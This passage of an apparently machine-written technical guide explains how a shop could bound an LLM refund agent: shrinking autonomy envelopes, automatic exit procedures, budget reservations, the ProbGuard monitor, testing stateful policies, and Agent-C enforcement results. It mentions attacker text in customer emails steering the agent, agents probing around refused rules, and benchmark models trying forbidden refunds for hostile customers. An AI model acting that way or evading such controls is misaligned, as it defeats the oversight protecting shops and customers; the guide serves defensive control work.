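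National rules can be stricter when a driver doesn't respond. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's new mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 system to perform the maneuver itself if the driver fails to take over. The shop can borrow this sequence of demand, wait and automatic stop, but it has to choose its own timings and find evidence that they are adequate.

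### Detecting the approach and choosing who takes over

The refund agent's exit condition is three payment failures in a row, so the shop can start preparing after the first one. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a way to do this for agents based on language models. Their design determines whether the agent is inside its ODD at all, and if so, how much freedom it has there. They call this freedom the autonomy envelope:

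E(w) = (L, Π, H)

Here w is the estimated state of the world, L the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and H the longest the agent may continue before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. A corridor is poorly lit but still within the domain, so the robot may use it at reduced speed.

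For the refund agent, the envelope could shrink with each failure:

| Payment failures in a row | Level of autonomy | Permitted tools | Calls before a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works alone | All | 20 |
| 1 | Works alone | All, but no refund that needs two payments | 5 |
| 2 | A person approves each refund | All, but no refund that needs two payments | 1 |
| 3 | Exit | None | 0 |

In the row for two failures, a person gets involved before the handover, so somebody at the shop already knows about the problem if the third payment fails.

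The shop next has to decide who provides the fallback. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) adapts the driving levels into five tiers for agents, T0 to T4. At T3, an agent handles a whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. One example is a trading monitor that closes minor alerts and passes on any that involve a restricted security. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen. If the agent cannot continue, the system itself moves as far as possible to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterward.

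Neither drivers nor shop employees can be relied on to be ready to take over. Hsu and colleagues cite research on automation, including driving, that found people who supervise a competent system become slow and disengaged, and readily approve whatever it proposes. They suggest checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. An employer can also occasionally insert a harmless but clearly wrong proposal and measure how many reviewers catch it. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

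The shop should therefore make the stop automatic, and have people finish open cases and decide when the agent may resume. The refund agent can stop making new refunds at once and then ask for help, whereas a car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver, because stopping on a motorway is dangerous. If nobody accepts the handover at 3 a.m., customers wait until morning, but the shop pays out no more money in the meantime.

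### Defining the stable state and carrying out the stop

A parked car with its brake on will stay where it is. The shop cannot create an equivalent state just by ending the agent's process, because a payment may still be in progress, a customer may be expecting money, and an order may still be locked so that no one else can work on it. In the Stanford center's terms, the shop would be settling for the state that is easiest to attain. The expected state should describe the shop's affairs:

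- Every payment has a confirmed outcome, or its money stays reserved and a person has the job of finding out what happened.
- No task is half finished without a record of what remains.
- No order is locked by the agent.
- Every affected customer has received an accurate notice.
- A person can continue from a written record without asking the model what it was doing.

Ordinary software should carry out the stop, because the model itself may have failed. Vehicle engineers disagree about whether a separate system should handle the equivalent task. Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated system for the minimal risk maneuver, whereas the ISO standard for these maneuvers treats them as a function of the automated driving system. The case for separation is stronger for an agent, because an attacker's text in a customer's email could influence both the refunds the model issues and its behavior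 during the stop.

The shop's exit program would work in this order:

1. It tells the enforcement point to refuse new refunds and raises the version number of the agent's authority, so that refunds already waiting in a queue fail their final check.
2. It asks the payment service about every payment in progress and updates the ledger. If the service does not answer, the money stays reserved.
3. It finishes or undoes each half-finished task.
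4. It releases locked orders and sends standard notices to customers.
5. It puts the open cases in the staff's queue, and raises an alarm if nobody accepts them within 15 minutes.

Blocking new refunds has to come first. Otherwise the agent could start another payment after the program has listed those in progress.

The construction zone shows why the program should not depend on whatever caused the exit. If the payment service is down, no program can confirm a payment or pay a customer the rest of a refund. The shop needs a version of the stable state that it can reach without the payment service. In that version, the shop records the debt in the ledger, keeps the money reserved, and notifies the customer that the rest of the refund will come later.

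The terms for resuming should depend on what caused the exit. After payment failures, an employee could require ten successful test requests over half an hour, then restore the envelope one row at a time. After a budget exit, the agent can resume once enough old refunds have left the 24-hour window. The refund total should be well below the exit trigger by then, or the agent will stop and start with every refund. In either case, a restart must not clear the payment history, and the system must recheck earlier approvals because they may be out of date.

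Sometimes an agent exits because of a condition that the shop never tested. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a claim that an agent is reliable stops applying once the agent operates outside its stated domain, permitted actions or controls. Expanding the domain normally requires new evidence. If the agent stopped because of a product recall, for example, the shop should test it on recall cases before letting it handle one.

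### Five responses to a limit

For many limits, an exit would be excessive. If the agent asks to refund $250, for example, the shop can refuse that call and let the conversation continue. The table compares five possible responses.

| Response | Example at the shop | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | Refuse a $250 refund | The limit concerns only that call | The agent keeps trying, or tries another route |
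| Pause | Hold all refunds until older ones leave the window | Time will restore the limit | Payments in progress and promises to customers do not pause |
| Ask a person | Have a manager decide a disputed refund | The decision needs judgment | Nobody is available, or the manager approves without looking |
| Reduce permissions | Allow order lookups but no refunds | One tool or service is in doubt | Another permitted tool has the same effect |
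| Undo earlier steps | Cancel a replacement order | The task cannot finish and its steps are reversible | The undoing fails or has new effects |

The shop's existing rules match these responses fairly directly. If a refund exceeds the $200 cap or the identity check is missing, refusing the refund is enough, because the agent can propose a smaller amount or carry out the check. The rate limit calls for a pause of at most five minutes. The $1,000 budget also recovers with time, but the wait can last most of a day, so customers need a person to take their cases in the meantime.

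Refusals also need a limit. An agent that has the same call refused ten times is wasting money and may be looking for a way around the rule, so the shop could treat repeated refusals as an exit condition. Experiments can partly answer whether to warn an agent or terminate it, and a later section covers some that compare the two.

### Finishing or undoing a half-finished task

A car that stops early has still completed part of its journey, and the passengers can continue from there. But a half-finished transaction may be worse than a finished one or none at all. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a $150 lamp for a $110 one. If the agent stops after ordering the new lamp, the customer will receive the cheaper lamp but not the $40 refund.

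Compensation is a new action that offsets a completed one. It differs from a database rollback, in which the change never becomes visible to anyone else. Hsu and colleagues grade agents' actions by how reversible they are, from reading records to moving money. Their grades show where the exchange can still go back:

| Step | Reversibility | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set aside the new lamp | Reversible | Return it to stock |
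| 2. Commit the replacement order | Partly reversible | Cancel the order |
| 3. Refund the $40 difference | Irreversible | Ask the customer to pay it back |
| 4. Notify the customer | Hard to reverse | Send a correction |

If the exit begins after step 2, the exit program can cancel the order and then return the lamp to stock, in that sequence because the order depends on the lamp. If it begins after step 3, the program should go forward and notify the customer, since the shop cannot simply take back the $40 refund. A step that is this hard to reverse should come as late in the task as possible, and the system should start it only if all the steps that must follow will fit within the limits.

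A compensating action can itself break a rule. At this shop, canceling an order triggers an automatic refund. If the cancellation software assumes that the customer paid for the replacement, undoing step 2 could send out $110 that the shop never received. The shop needs to test each compensating action as carefully as the original one. The action also needs permission to run during the exit, when the agent's ordinary permissions are gone, and an idempotency key so that a retry does not repeat it. If it fails, the task goes to a person, along with a record of which steps remain in effect.

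### Leaving enough budget for a clean exit

An ODD mostly describes a vehicle's surroundings, such as the type of road, the weather and the traffic. The vehicle can drive toward a border of its ODD, but driving doesn't use up these conditions. An agent's own actions do use up its budget, and the actions needed for a clean exit may draw on the same budget. The refund agent faces both kinds of limit, since the payment service's reliability is part of its surroundings and the $1,000 is a budget that its own actions use up.

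A budget has the advantage that the ledger knows exactly how much is left. The shop can therefore calculate when the agent has to stop:

trigger point = limit − cost of a clean exit

The cost changes as the agent works, so the enforcement point should use the value that would apply after the proposed payment. It allows a payment only if:

paid or reserved so far + this payment + cost of a clean exit afterward ≤ limit

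Suppose the agent has paid out $600 of its $1,000 limit and has three open cases. One customer is returning a $180 desk, bought with $120 on a card and $60 on a gift card, so the refund needs two payments. The other two want refunds for a $150 lamp and a $100 rug. The shop gives a $10 credit to any customer whose case it hands over before paying anything, and it finishes any refund it has begun. All earlier refunds stay within the 24-hour window during the example.

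| Event | Paid out | Cost of a clean exit | Trigger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three cases are open | $600 | $30, for three credits | $970 |
| The agent pays the desk's $120 | $720 | $80, for the desk's other $60 and two credits | $920 |
| The agent pays $150 for the lamp | $870 | $70, for the desk's $60 and one credit | $930 |
| The agent proposes $100 for the rug, and the exit begins | $870 | $70 | $930 |
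| The exit program pays the desk's $60 | $930 | $10, for one credit | $990 |
| The exit program credits the rug's buyer | $940 | $0 | $1,000 |

A simple budget check would have allowed the rug refund, since $870 and $100 make $970. That would have left $30 to pay the $60 still owed to the desk's buyer. The new condition also counts that $60, which brings the total to $1,030, over the $1,000 limit, so the enforcement point refuses the payment. The shop ends the day $60 under its limit, and the rug's buyer has a $10 credit and a place in the staff's queue.

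The shop can use its existing ledger for this by recording the cost of a clean exit as a reservation and adjusting it in the same atomic step as each payment. The ledger already keeps the total of spent and reserved money within the limit, so that guarantee then covers the closing steps too. Several copies of the agent can share the budget safely because each copy's closing costs are already in the reserved total.

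A clean exit must also fit within the other limits. If the agent made the desk and lamp payments within the last five minutes, the desk's remaining $60 is the third refund in that time, so the credit has to wait if it counts as a refund. The same formula works for limits on time, tokens or tool calls. If each closing step may need one retry, the shop should allow for twice as many calls.

### Predicting a violation with ProbGuard

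The ledger can't calculate how likely the payment service is to fail three times in a row. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that estimates such probabilities from an agent's past runs. It works as follows:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
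2. The software counts how often each state follows another in recorded runs. In one example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", or about 17%.
3. During a new run, the software calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

The counts form a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. A possible transition might never occur in a small sample, so Wang and colleagues adjust the estimates:

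P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number from i to any state, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. If the agent has left a state 30 times and three states can follow it, a state that has never followed it still gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

Suppose that, in the shop's records, the retry after one failed payment fails 30% of the time and the retry after two fails 50% of the time. A success ends the task. After one failure, the chance of reaching three is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the probability of staying safe is 0.85. After two failures, that probability is 0.5. A monitor with θ = 0.9 would intervene after the first failure and one with θ = 0.7 after the second, but one with θ = 0.3 would not intervene before the third.

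Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, with seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. They measured how far ahead of the violation ProbGuard gave its warning, and counted false alarms in separate safe runs. The last column compares the warnings with the ten seconds that Regulation 157's original text gives a driver.

| Threshold θ | False alarms on safe runs | Shortest average warning | Median | Longest | Scenarios with at least ten seconds |
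|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 3 of 7 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 3 of 7 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 6 of 7 |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so a warning at that setting carries little information. At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice, which is too short for a handover. ProbGuard still warned earlier than REDriver, an existing predictor, in most scenarios, though Wang and colleagues note that the two systems' thresholds measure different things.

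The second test used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated language model. After a warning, the monitor either stopped the task or added a description of the risk to the model's prompt so the model could change its plan.

| Response to a warning | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
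| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add the risk to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but at least 87% of tasks ended without an accident or a result. Describing the risk to the model preserved most of the completed tasks, but about one run in seven was still unsafe because the model could ignore or mishandle the warning. These results support a graded response, in which an early, uncertain warning changes the plan and only a strong one stops the task.

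Wang and colleagues learned each model from just 30 runs. They would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a household estimate was within 0.1 of the true probability. A weaker guarantee for driving required 185 to 1,016 runs. Both guarantees assume that the chosen states contain everything relevant to what happens next. If the shop's states recorded only the number of failures, a brief glitch and an outage that had lasted since noon would look the same. The learned model also stays fixed while the monitor runs, so a change of payment service or language model could make its probabilities wrong.

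Prediction should be fast enough for the refund agent. Wang and colleagues kept the delay below 50 milliseconds per decision with 32 states by calculating the probabilities in advance. Accuracy is the greater concern, so the shop should use predictions only for steps that are easy to reverse, such as alerting an employee or holding back two-part refunds. Mandatory stops should still depend on the ledger and the count of failures.

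## Testing a stateful policy and changing it safely

A rule about history can be well formed, run on an accurate ledger and still enforce something other than what the shop meant. A solver can find many such mistakes in stateless Cedar policies, but conditions on history lose that analysis, so the shop has to rely mainly on tests. A test of a stateful rule consists of a history and the correct decision on its last call. The shop can build up its tests in this order:

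1. Write histories that end just inside and just outside each limit.
2. Add calls that arrive in the wrong order, overlap, fail or repeat.
3. Run complete, legitimate tasks and confirm that they can finish.
4. Replay recorded histories through the new rule.
5. Run the rule on live traffic in log-only mode, which records its decisions without enforcing them.

InfoQ reports that AWS intends Dogwood's reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for production. The shop can therefore use it for the early steps, before changing anything on the live gateway.

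### Histories on both sides of a limit

The first set of tests is for the identity rule, in the version where a check stays valid for 30 minutes.

| History | Correct decision on the last request |
|---|---|
| Ana passes the check at 10:00:00, and the agent requests her refund at 10:30:00 | Allow |
| Ana passes the check at 10:00:00, and the agent requests her refund at 10:30:01 | Refuse |
| Ana fails the check at 10:00, and the agent requests her refund at 10:01 | Refuse |
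| Ana's check times out at 10:00, and the agent requests her refund at 10:01 | Refuse |
| Ana passes the check at 10:00, and the agent requests a refund for Ben at 10:01 | Refuse |
| The agent requests Ana's refund at 10:00, she passes the check at 10:01, and it asks again at 10:02 | Allow |

The first two histories differ by one second and show whether a check that is exactly 30 minutes old still counts. Guan's two versions of the sliding window differed on this. The history with Ben catches a rule that doesn't match customer numbers, which a test with a single customer can't do. The last history catches a monitor that never recovers from an early request.

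For the budget, suppose a developer writes the ledger's query with SUM(DISTINCT amount), which counts repeated amounts only once. The Dogwood version would have the same bug if the developer left out the variable for each event's position. The refunds in these tests are ten minutes apart so that the rate limit doesn't refuse any of them and hide the budget rule's decision.

| Earlier refunds | New request | Correct decision | Faulty rule |
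|---|---|---|---|
| $200, $190, $180, $170, $160 | $100 | Allow, total $1,000 | Allow |
| $200, $190, $180, $170, $160 | $101 | Refuse, total $1,001 | Refuse |
| $200, $190, $180, $170, $160, $100, starting at 10:00 on Monday | $50 at 9:59 on Tuesday | Refuse, total $1,050 | Refuse |
| $200, $190, $180, $170, $160, $100, starting at 10:00 on Monday | $50 at 10:01 on Tuesday | Allow, total $850 | Allow |
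| Five refunds of $200 | $200 | Refuse, total $1,200 | Allow, because it counts only $200 |

The faulty rule uses the correct limit, to the dollar, and the correct window, to the minute. It fails only on the last history, but in use it would let the agent make any number of $200 refunds. Tests therefore need repeated values as well as values near the limit.

### Overlapping, failed and repeated calls

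To test overlapping requests, the shop can start with $800 already refunded and send ten $200 requests at once. Exactly one should reach the payment service. A single run may miss a race, because the first request can finish before the second begins. A fake payment service that holds every payment for a few seconds makes the requests overlap reliably. If the ledger counts only finished payments, all ten requests will reach the fake service before the first payment finishes.

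The fake service should also produce a definite failure, a timeout after a successful payment, and a timeout without a payment. The ledger should release the money after the definite failure and keep it reserved after either timeout. A retry with the same idempotency key should leave one reservation and one payment. The shop should stop the ledger between a reservation and its payment, restart it, and confirm the reservation is still there.

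A policy that refuses everything would pass every test whose correct answer is "refuse", so the shop also needs tests in which a whole task succeeds. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents with an analyzer that makes both kinds of test. The analyzer tries every sequence of modeled events up to a chosen length, looking for a forbidden result and for a useful one. If it finds neither, it labels the policy "vacuous". In one task, an agent had to remove the private fields from a report and send the rest to the right person once. The analyzer labeled the policy vacuous for sequences of up to five events because the task takes six. Searching up to six events took less than a second, but searching up to eight visited 12.3 million states and took about two and a half minutes, so exhaustive search is practical only for short tasks.

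### Replaying recorded histories

Replay tests a new rule on calls that agents have already made. Tools such as clawpatrol's *Testing* command and the simulator in ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* run recorded calls through a candidate policy without executing them. clawpatrol reports every decision that changed, so a developer can run the command automatically after each edit.

Once a new policy refuses an action that the original run allowed, the rest of the recording is less informative, because the agent might have acted differently after the refusal. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent through Cedar policies drafted by language models. The policies blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that tried to change a record, depending on the setup, and most of those runs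 were ordinary tasks. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before a change. The recordings can't show in how many runs the agent would have done so after a refusal. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their rules covered, not whether the tasks could still finish. They warn that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch off protection altogether.

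### Running in log-only mode

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two log-only settings. One applies to a single policy and leaves the rest in force. The other applies to the whole policy engine, so using it to test a new rate limit would also turn off the $200 cap.

The most useful measurement is the number of requests whose decision the new policy would have changed. If this number stays at zero, AWS treats that as evidence that the policy will not block current traffic. The shop can then start enforcing the policy, and return it to log-only mode if it causes trouble. Either change takes effect within a few seconds. AWS compares each trial policy only with the enforced policies, not with other trial policies, so the results do not show what two new rules would do together. Some evaluations may be incomplete, and AWS counts these separately.

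Seeing no changed decisions in log-only mode is weak evidence that a limit works. If the shop usually refunds $600 a day, both the correct budget rule and the faulty one would record no changed decisions for weeks. Log-only mode is good for finding rules that are too strict, but finding rules that are too loose requires tests at the limit.

Logging refusals without enforcing them can also overstate how often a budget would refuse calls. Suppose the agent makes five $200 refunds on Monday morning and a sixth in the afternoon. The log records a refusal for the sixth, but the customer still gets the money, so the total rises to $1,200. When the first refund leaves the window on Tuesday, the total falls to $1,000, and the log records another refusal for the next $200 request. If the budget had been enforced, the total would have been $800 and that request would have passed. The first refusal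 in each burst is therefore more reliable than the overall count of refusals.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Some mistakes can be found before the agent runs. Many developers build agents as workflow graphs, where each node is a step and the arrows show which steps may follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from programs written with four common frameworks, then runs six structural checks for defects such as a step with no way out. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them.

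Agentproof can also check a rule about order on every path through the graph. Suppose the shop builds its refund agent like this, for customers who return several items:

```
start -> look up order -> refund -> another item? -> notify -> end
                            ^             |
                            +-------------+
```

The rule is that a notice must follow each refund before the next one. Its monitor has three states: nothing owed, notice owed and violated. Agentproof searches pairs of a graph step and a monitor state:

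| Step | Monitor state after it |
|---|---|
| Look up order | Nothing owed |
| Refund | Notice owed |
| Another item? | Notice owed |
| Refund | Violated |

The search returns this path as an example of the violation. Six steps and three monitor states give at most 18 pairs to check, so the search ends even though the loop could run forever.

Xavier and colleagues tested 15 policies on 18 workflows they had written. Checking every path through one workflow revealed a missing human review that ten random runs had not. The workflows included deliberate defects, so the results do not show how common such defects are in practice.

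All 15 policies were safety properties that fit one of the seven forms in Agentproof's rule language. This is weak evidence that the seven forms are enough, because the same people designed the language and wrote the policies, as they acknowledge. The language has no operators for referring to past events, which makes approvals hard to express. One policy is meant to require approval for software deployments, but its formula requires an approval after each deployment and before the next, so an unapproved first deployment would pass. Agentproof avoids this problem for human approvals with a separate check, which removes all human steps from the graph and looks for a path that still reaches a sensitive tool.

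A graph contains the names of steps but not the data that passes through them. The refund loop could pay out $20 or $20,000, so the graph cannot show whether the agent will stay within $1,000. It can show that an identity check comes before every refund, but not whether the customer passed or the refund went to the same customer. Agentproof's language can limit the number of steps between two events, but not the time. Agentproof also explores paths that the program's conditions would rule out, which can cause false alarms. If a language model can choose any tool at every step, the graph allows every order, and the check will report a violation of almost any ordering rule. The shop then has to enforce the rule at run time.

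### Rules drafted by language models

Temporal formulas are difficult to write, so many teams will have a language model draft them from a written policy. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that does this. It splits the document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood cannot enforce, translates the rest, and checks each result with Dogwood's tools. If a check fails, the service returns the errors to the model for another attempt. The service should set aside the shop's budget rule, because the budget applies across all sessions.

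These checks confirm that a rule is well formed and uses the right tool names. AWS notes that they do not confirm that the rule means what its author intended, and it gives no accuracy figures. In one of its examples, a bank limits the total "transferred" in 12 hours without specifying whether failed transfers count. The service counted every attempt, which is the stricter reading, but the bank might have meant only successful transfers.

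Other research also finds that correct syntax is much easier for language models than correct meaning. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), models write syntactically valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but no study has found an error rate for meaning below 10% on open-ended subjects. In an aerospace example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, treated "unless" as a simple "not" when it meant "until a condition occurs". *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested newer models on 1,475 formulas and found that they succeeded less often as the formulas became more complex. The length of the English sentence predicted success less consistently.

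The best recent models draft usable rules for many tasks. In *Sapien*, four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote a stateful policy for each task from the user's request. Of 97 short tasks, agents under these policies completed one to five fewer than agents without a policy. Some policies were too strict because the model had guessed wrong about the data. One required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Others were too loose, including one that fixed which payment the agent could edit but not who would receive it. Another constrained a parameter that did not exist and left the real one unrestricted. Checking the policy against the tool's definition would have caught this mistake.

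Automatic consistency checks miss most errors in meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system with five such tests, for problems like duplicate rules and rules that both allow and deny the same access. When researchers deliberately put errors into correct policies, the tests caught only 9.2%. Such tests miss a rule that gives access to a patient's whole record instead of one identifier, for example, because the rule is still consistent.

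*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking the formal rules against the original text for coverage (every written requirement has at least one formal rule) and faithfulness (the text justifies every formal rule). The shop can also have someone who has not seen the draft write the test histories from the English policy. If a test conflicts with the rule, one of them is wrong or the English is ambiguous.

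### When a wider permission breaks a task

Changing a correct policy brings its own risks. With stateless rules, widening a permission can only allow more calls. But if the agent uses up permissions, widening one can also block calls, because an early call may take a permission that a later call needs.

Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The first permission covers one deletion of B and the second covers one deletion of A. For each call, the monitor goes down the list and uses the first matching permission that is still available. Now suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either object:

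| Calls | Original permissions | After widening the first |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, then B | Both succeed | A uses the first permission, and B fails |
| A, then A | The second A fails | Both succeed |

The change breaks a working task and permits a forbidden one. A test that deleted B first would miss both problems. The shop could make the same mistake with approvals if it widened the approval for a lamp refund to cover a sofa refund that already has its own approval.

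A better-designed monitor cannot always avoid this. Suppose one permission covers deleting A or B, another covers deleting A or C, and the agent starts with A. The monitor has to choose which permission to use before the agent requests the next deletion. Using the first means the agent can no longer delete B, and using the second means it can no longer delete C.

Agenra checks a revision by following the old and new permissions side by side. It builds a set of pairs, each recording how much the agent has used under the old quotas and under the new ones. The set must meet three conditions:

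1. It contains the starting pair, in which the agent has used nothing.
2. For every pair in the set, the new permissions accept every call that the old ones would accept.
3. Each such call leads to another pair in the set.

Every sequence that worked before, of any length, will then still work, because each accepted call leads to a pair with the same guarantee. This relation is called a simulation. If the shop raises a quota from two refunds to three, the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are enough, since the old quota accepts nothing after two. The widened deletion permission fails the test because after the agent deletes A, the old list still allows a deletion of B, but the new list allows only a deletion of A.

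Some changes pass without a search for pairs. These include raising a quota, adding a permission at the end of the list, and reordering permissions that never match the same call. For other changes to finite quotas, Agenra proposes a set of pairs and the Lean proof assistant checks it.

Shivakumar and colleagues tried this on 51 revisions they had written, using a separate exhaustive search to find which broke a task. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every task, 16 by their structure and five by simulation. It certified none of the other 30, and replaying the lost tasks confirmed each failure. Agenra also certified a real change that raised an open-source application's free quota from five messages to ten.

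The guarantee assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies. It also relies on unverified Python code to translate the policy and pass on the calls. Agenra's quotas do not recover over time, and a failed call still uses up its permission, so the result does not cover the shop's 24-hour budget. A change that Agenra does not certify may still be harmless, and the 51 revisions do not show how often it would certify real revisions.

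A change that keeps every old task working can still allow new harm. For example, adding a second permission to delete A preserves the old tasks but lets the agent delete A twice. The shop therefore has to rerun its tests for forbidden histories after every change, including any that Agenra has certified.

### Changing rules while sessions are open

On AWS's service, changing a temporal policy can end open sessions. The next request with an old session ID then fails with a conflict error, and the application has to start a new session. AWS ends these sessions because a session's history is meaningful only under the policies in force when it began.

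The new session's empty history makes some rules stricter and others looser. The stricter rules inconvenience customers. A customer who has already passed an identity check must pass it again, and the monitor no longer finds a manager's earlier approval. The rate limit, however, restarts from zero, so the agent can make three more refunds immediately, which can cost money.

The shop can reduce the disruption by pausing new conversations, letting open ones finish and then making the change. Its application should handle the conflict error by opening a new session and repeating the identity check. If it then resends a refund, it must use the original idempotency key. AWS makes no exception for log-only policies, so the shop should plan for open sessions to end when a trial begins and again when enforcement starts.

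A ledger keeps its history when the limit changes, so an agent can end up over a new limit without having broken a rule. Suppose the shop lowers the budget from $1,000 to $600 at noon, when the agent has already paid out $700 and has reserved $60 for the second half of a refund. The ledger should refuse new refunds until enough old ones have left the window. It should still pay the $60 without checking the new limit, because otherwise the customer would be left with half a refund. Queued refunds that have not begun should go through a new decision, which the shop can force by raising the version number of the agent's authority. The shop should test new, half-paid and queued refunds before it lowers the limit.

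## What enforcement did to compliance and task success in experiments

Tests with fixed histories show whether a rule gives the right decisions, but not what an agent does after a refusal. It may correct its mistake and finish the job, or it may keep trying until the customer gives up. Researchers have studied this by running agents on the same tasks with and without enforcement. Most of the models they used date from 2025 or early 2026, so the differences between settings are more informative than the error rates without enforcement, which describe those models and not current ones.

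### Checking each call with a solver

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, which checks a call while the model is still producing it. Its rules can require one call before or after another, and they can look up facts in the tools' own data. One rule lets an agent open an order only after it has identified the customer who owns that order. Another sends refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Agent-C handles each call as follows:

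1. The model writes a call.
2. A solver takes the rules, the history and the proposed call, and determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules.
3. If one could, Agent-C releases the call. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model write another.
4. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message for the model to read.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the tool's name and choose different words from there. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C resends the whole prompt.

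The researchers used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and three smaller Qwen3 models, all released in 2025. Across all 199 tasks, enforcement raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

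The hostile customers account for much of the original shortfall. On the ordinary tasks, both models already followed the rules in about 86% of runs, but on the hostile retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 23.5%. In one hostile retail task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The model tried to make the refund, although its prompt contained the rule against it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

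The table shows the ordinary tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Tasks and model | Followed the rules, no enforcement | Completed, no enforcement | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
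| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Over both domains, completion rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to the conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. (The preprint's abstract gives higher figures, but these are the ones that match the results by domain.)

This increase is hard to interpret because a run counted as complete only if the agent also followed the rules. Without enforcement, an agent that looked up an order too early scored zero even if it then solved the customer's problem. Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 37.7% of its retail runs, so its completion rate could not have exceeded 37.7%. Enforcement removed that ceiling, so some of the gain may come from runs that would have solved the problem anyway, but with a violation.

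Enforcement also took time. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without it.

### Why 100% refers only to the encoded rules

Agent-C releases a call only if the solver finds that the rules can still be satisfied, so the perfect score follows from its design. The score shows that the software worked, but it doesn't measure compliance with requirements that the researchers left out of the rules or translated wrongly.

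The airline and retail policies, for example, require an explicit yes from the customer before some changes. To make this checkable, the researchers gave the agent a tool called "action_confirmed", which only adds an approval to the history. The model decides when to call it. If the model calls it after a customer has said "I suppose so, but what would it cost?", the history satisfies the rule and the run counts as conforming.

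The rules also cover only tool calls, so an agent can follow all of them while telling a customer something false. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while it checks a call, so it does not rule out stale authorization.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules from the policy document. Its rules differed from the hand-written ones, mostly by including extra checks. Under both sets, Qwen3-8B scored 100% for conformance and completed 42.1% of the tasks. This is encouraging for teams that cannot write formal rules, but it also shows that a conformance score of 100% cannot be used to distinguish one set of rules from another.

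### Whether refusals help agents finish

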